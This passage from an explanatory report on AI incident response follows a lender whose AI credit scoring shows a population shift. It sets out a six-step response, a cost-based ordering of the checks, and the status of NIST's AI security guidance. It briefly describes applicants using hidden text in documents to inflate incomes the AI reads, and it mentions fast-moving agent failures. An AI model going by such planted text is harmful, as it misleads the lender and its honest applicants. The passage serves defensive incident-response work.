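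The change could have an ordinary cause, such as an advertising campaign that attracted people with secure jobs. It could be caused by a fault in the pipeline (the software that prepares the data), such as an update that replaces missing debts with zero. Or it could be caused by an attack in which dozens of applicants use the same hidden text to inflate their incomes. The PSI would be the same in all three cases. Statisticians may look for a change in the population, and security analysts may never see the alarm.

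NIST is planning guidance that separates such events by cause. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may divide its updated incident response guidance into Part A for cybersecurity incidents and Part B for the rest. That division makes sense once a team knows what has happened. At the lender, nobody would know which part to use when the alarm went off, so both teams need to begin with the same steps.

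One workable order is:

| Step | What to do | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the evidence | Copy the week's documents, inputs, logs and model versions before anyone repairs or restarts anything | Security team |
| 2. Limit the harm | Hold the suspicious approvals, stop automatic income entries and postpone retraining | Head of lending operations |
| 3. Check the pipeline | List recent changes, count missing values and rerun last month's documents | Data engineers |
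| 4. Look for an attack | Search for hidden text, unusual edits, and clusters by account or employer | Security team |
| 5. Look for ordinary change | Check advertising, the season, competitors' prices and the economy | Statisticians |
| 6. Test what is left | Remove the part of the shift that the team has explained and run the test again | Statisticians and security team |

The lender should save the evidence before making repairs, which can overwrite it. Participants in NIST's workshop stressed that responders need useful evidence and a view into the systems in use. The lender should also postpone retraining, because the next model could learn from false data. It gets about 330 applications a day, and holding those in the safest band for one day would delay about 87 people, most of them probably honest, so it should set a time limit on the hold.

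The order of the three checks depends on more than which cause is likeliest. Suppose the lender puts the chance of ordinary change at 70%, a broken pipeline at 27% and an attack at 3%. Each hour before it finds the cause costs $20, $200 or $2,000 respectively. Multiplying each probability by its hourly cost gives an expected cost of $14 an hour for ordinary change, $54 for a broken pipeline and $60 for an attack. If the pipeline check takes two hours, the search for an attack four and the study of ordinary change eight, the best order comes from dividing each expected cost by the time its check takes:

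- pipeline: $54 / 2 = 27
- attack: $60 / 4 = 15
- ordinary change: $14 / 8 = 1.75

Checking in this order has an expected cost of $664. Checking for ordinary change first, because it is the most likely cause, and for an attack last would raise the expected cost to $1,492. These figures hold if each check always identifies its cause and one team does all three in turn. With separate teams, the lender can check for a broken pipeline and an attack at the same time.

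Step 6 guards against stopping too soon. Suppose the engineers find and correct the missing debts, and the safest band falls from 26% to 23%. The test statistic is then about 10.7, still above 9.49, so something besides the broken pipeline has probably changed too. If nobody can explain the remainder, the lender should record it as unexplained. Calling it ordinary change by default would teach staff to overlook the kind of small shift that an attacker would try to hide.

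People may be too slow to carry out these steps when the assistant can act on its own. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. The lender should therefore automate the first two steps and leave the diagnosis to people.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

In 2023, Ee and colleagues noted that NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, had about 1,000 entries and that AI had no equivalent. NIST has since begun to adapt that catalogue for AI systems through a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. It is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve.

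*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of that adaptation, published on 16 December 2025 with comments due by 30 January 2026. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. Drift and bias that arise without an attacker fit this scheme less naturally than poisoning and prompt injection do, so the lender would still need other guidance for them.

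NIST held three working sessions on the voluntary profile in April and May 2026. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* had reported that NIST expected to publish a full initial public draft later in the year. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the name change doesn't exclude the lender's scoring model and assistant from the project.
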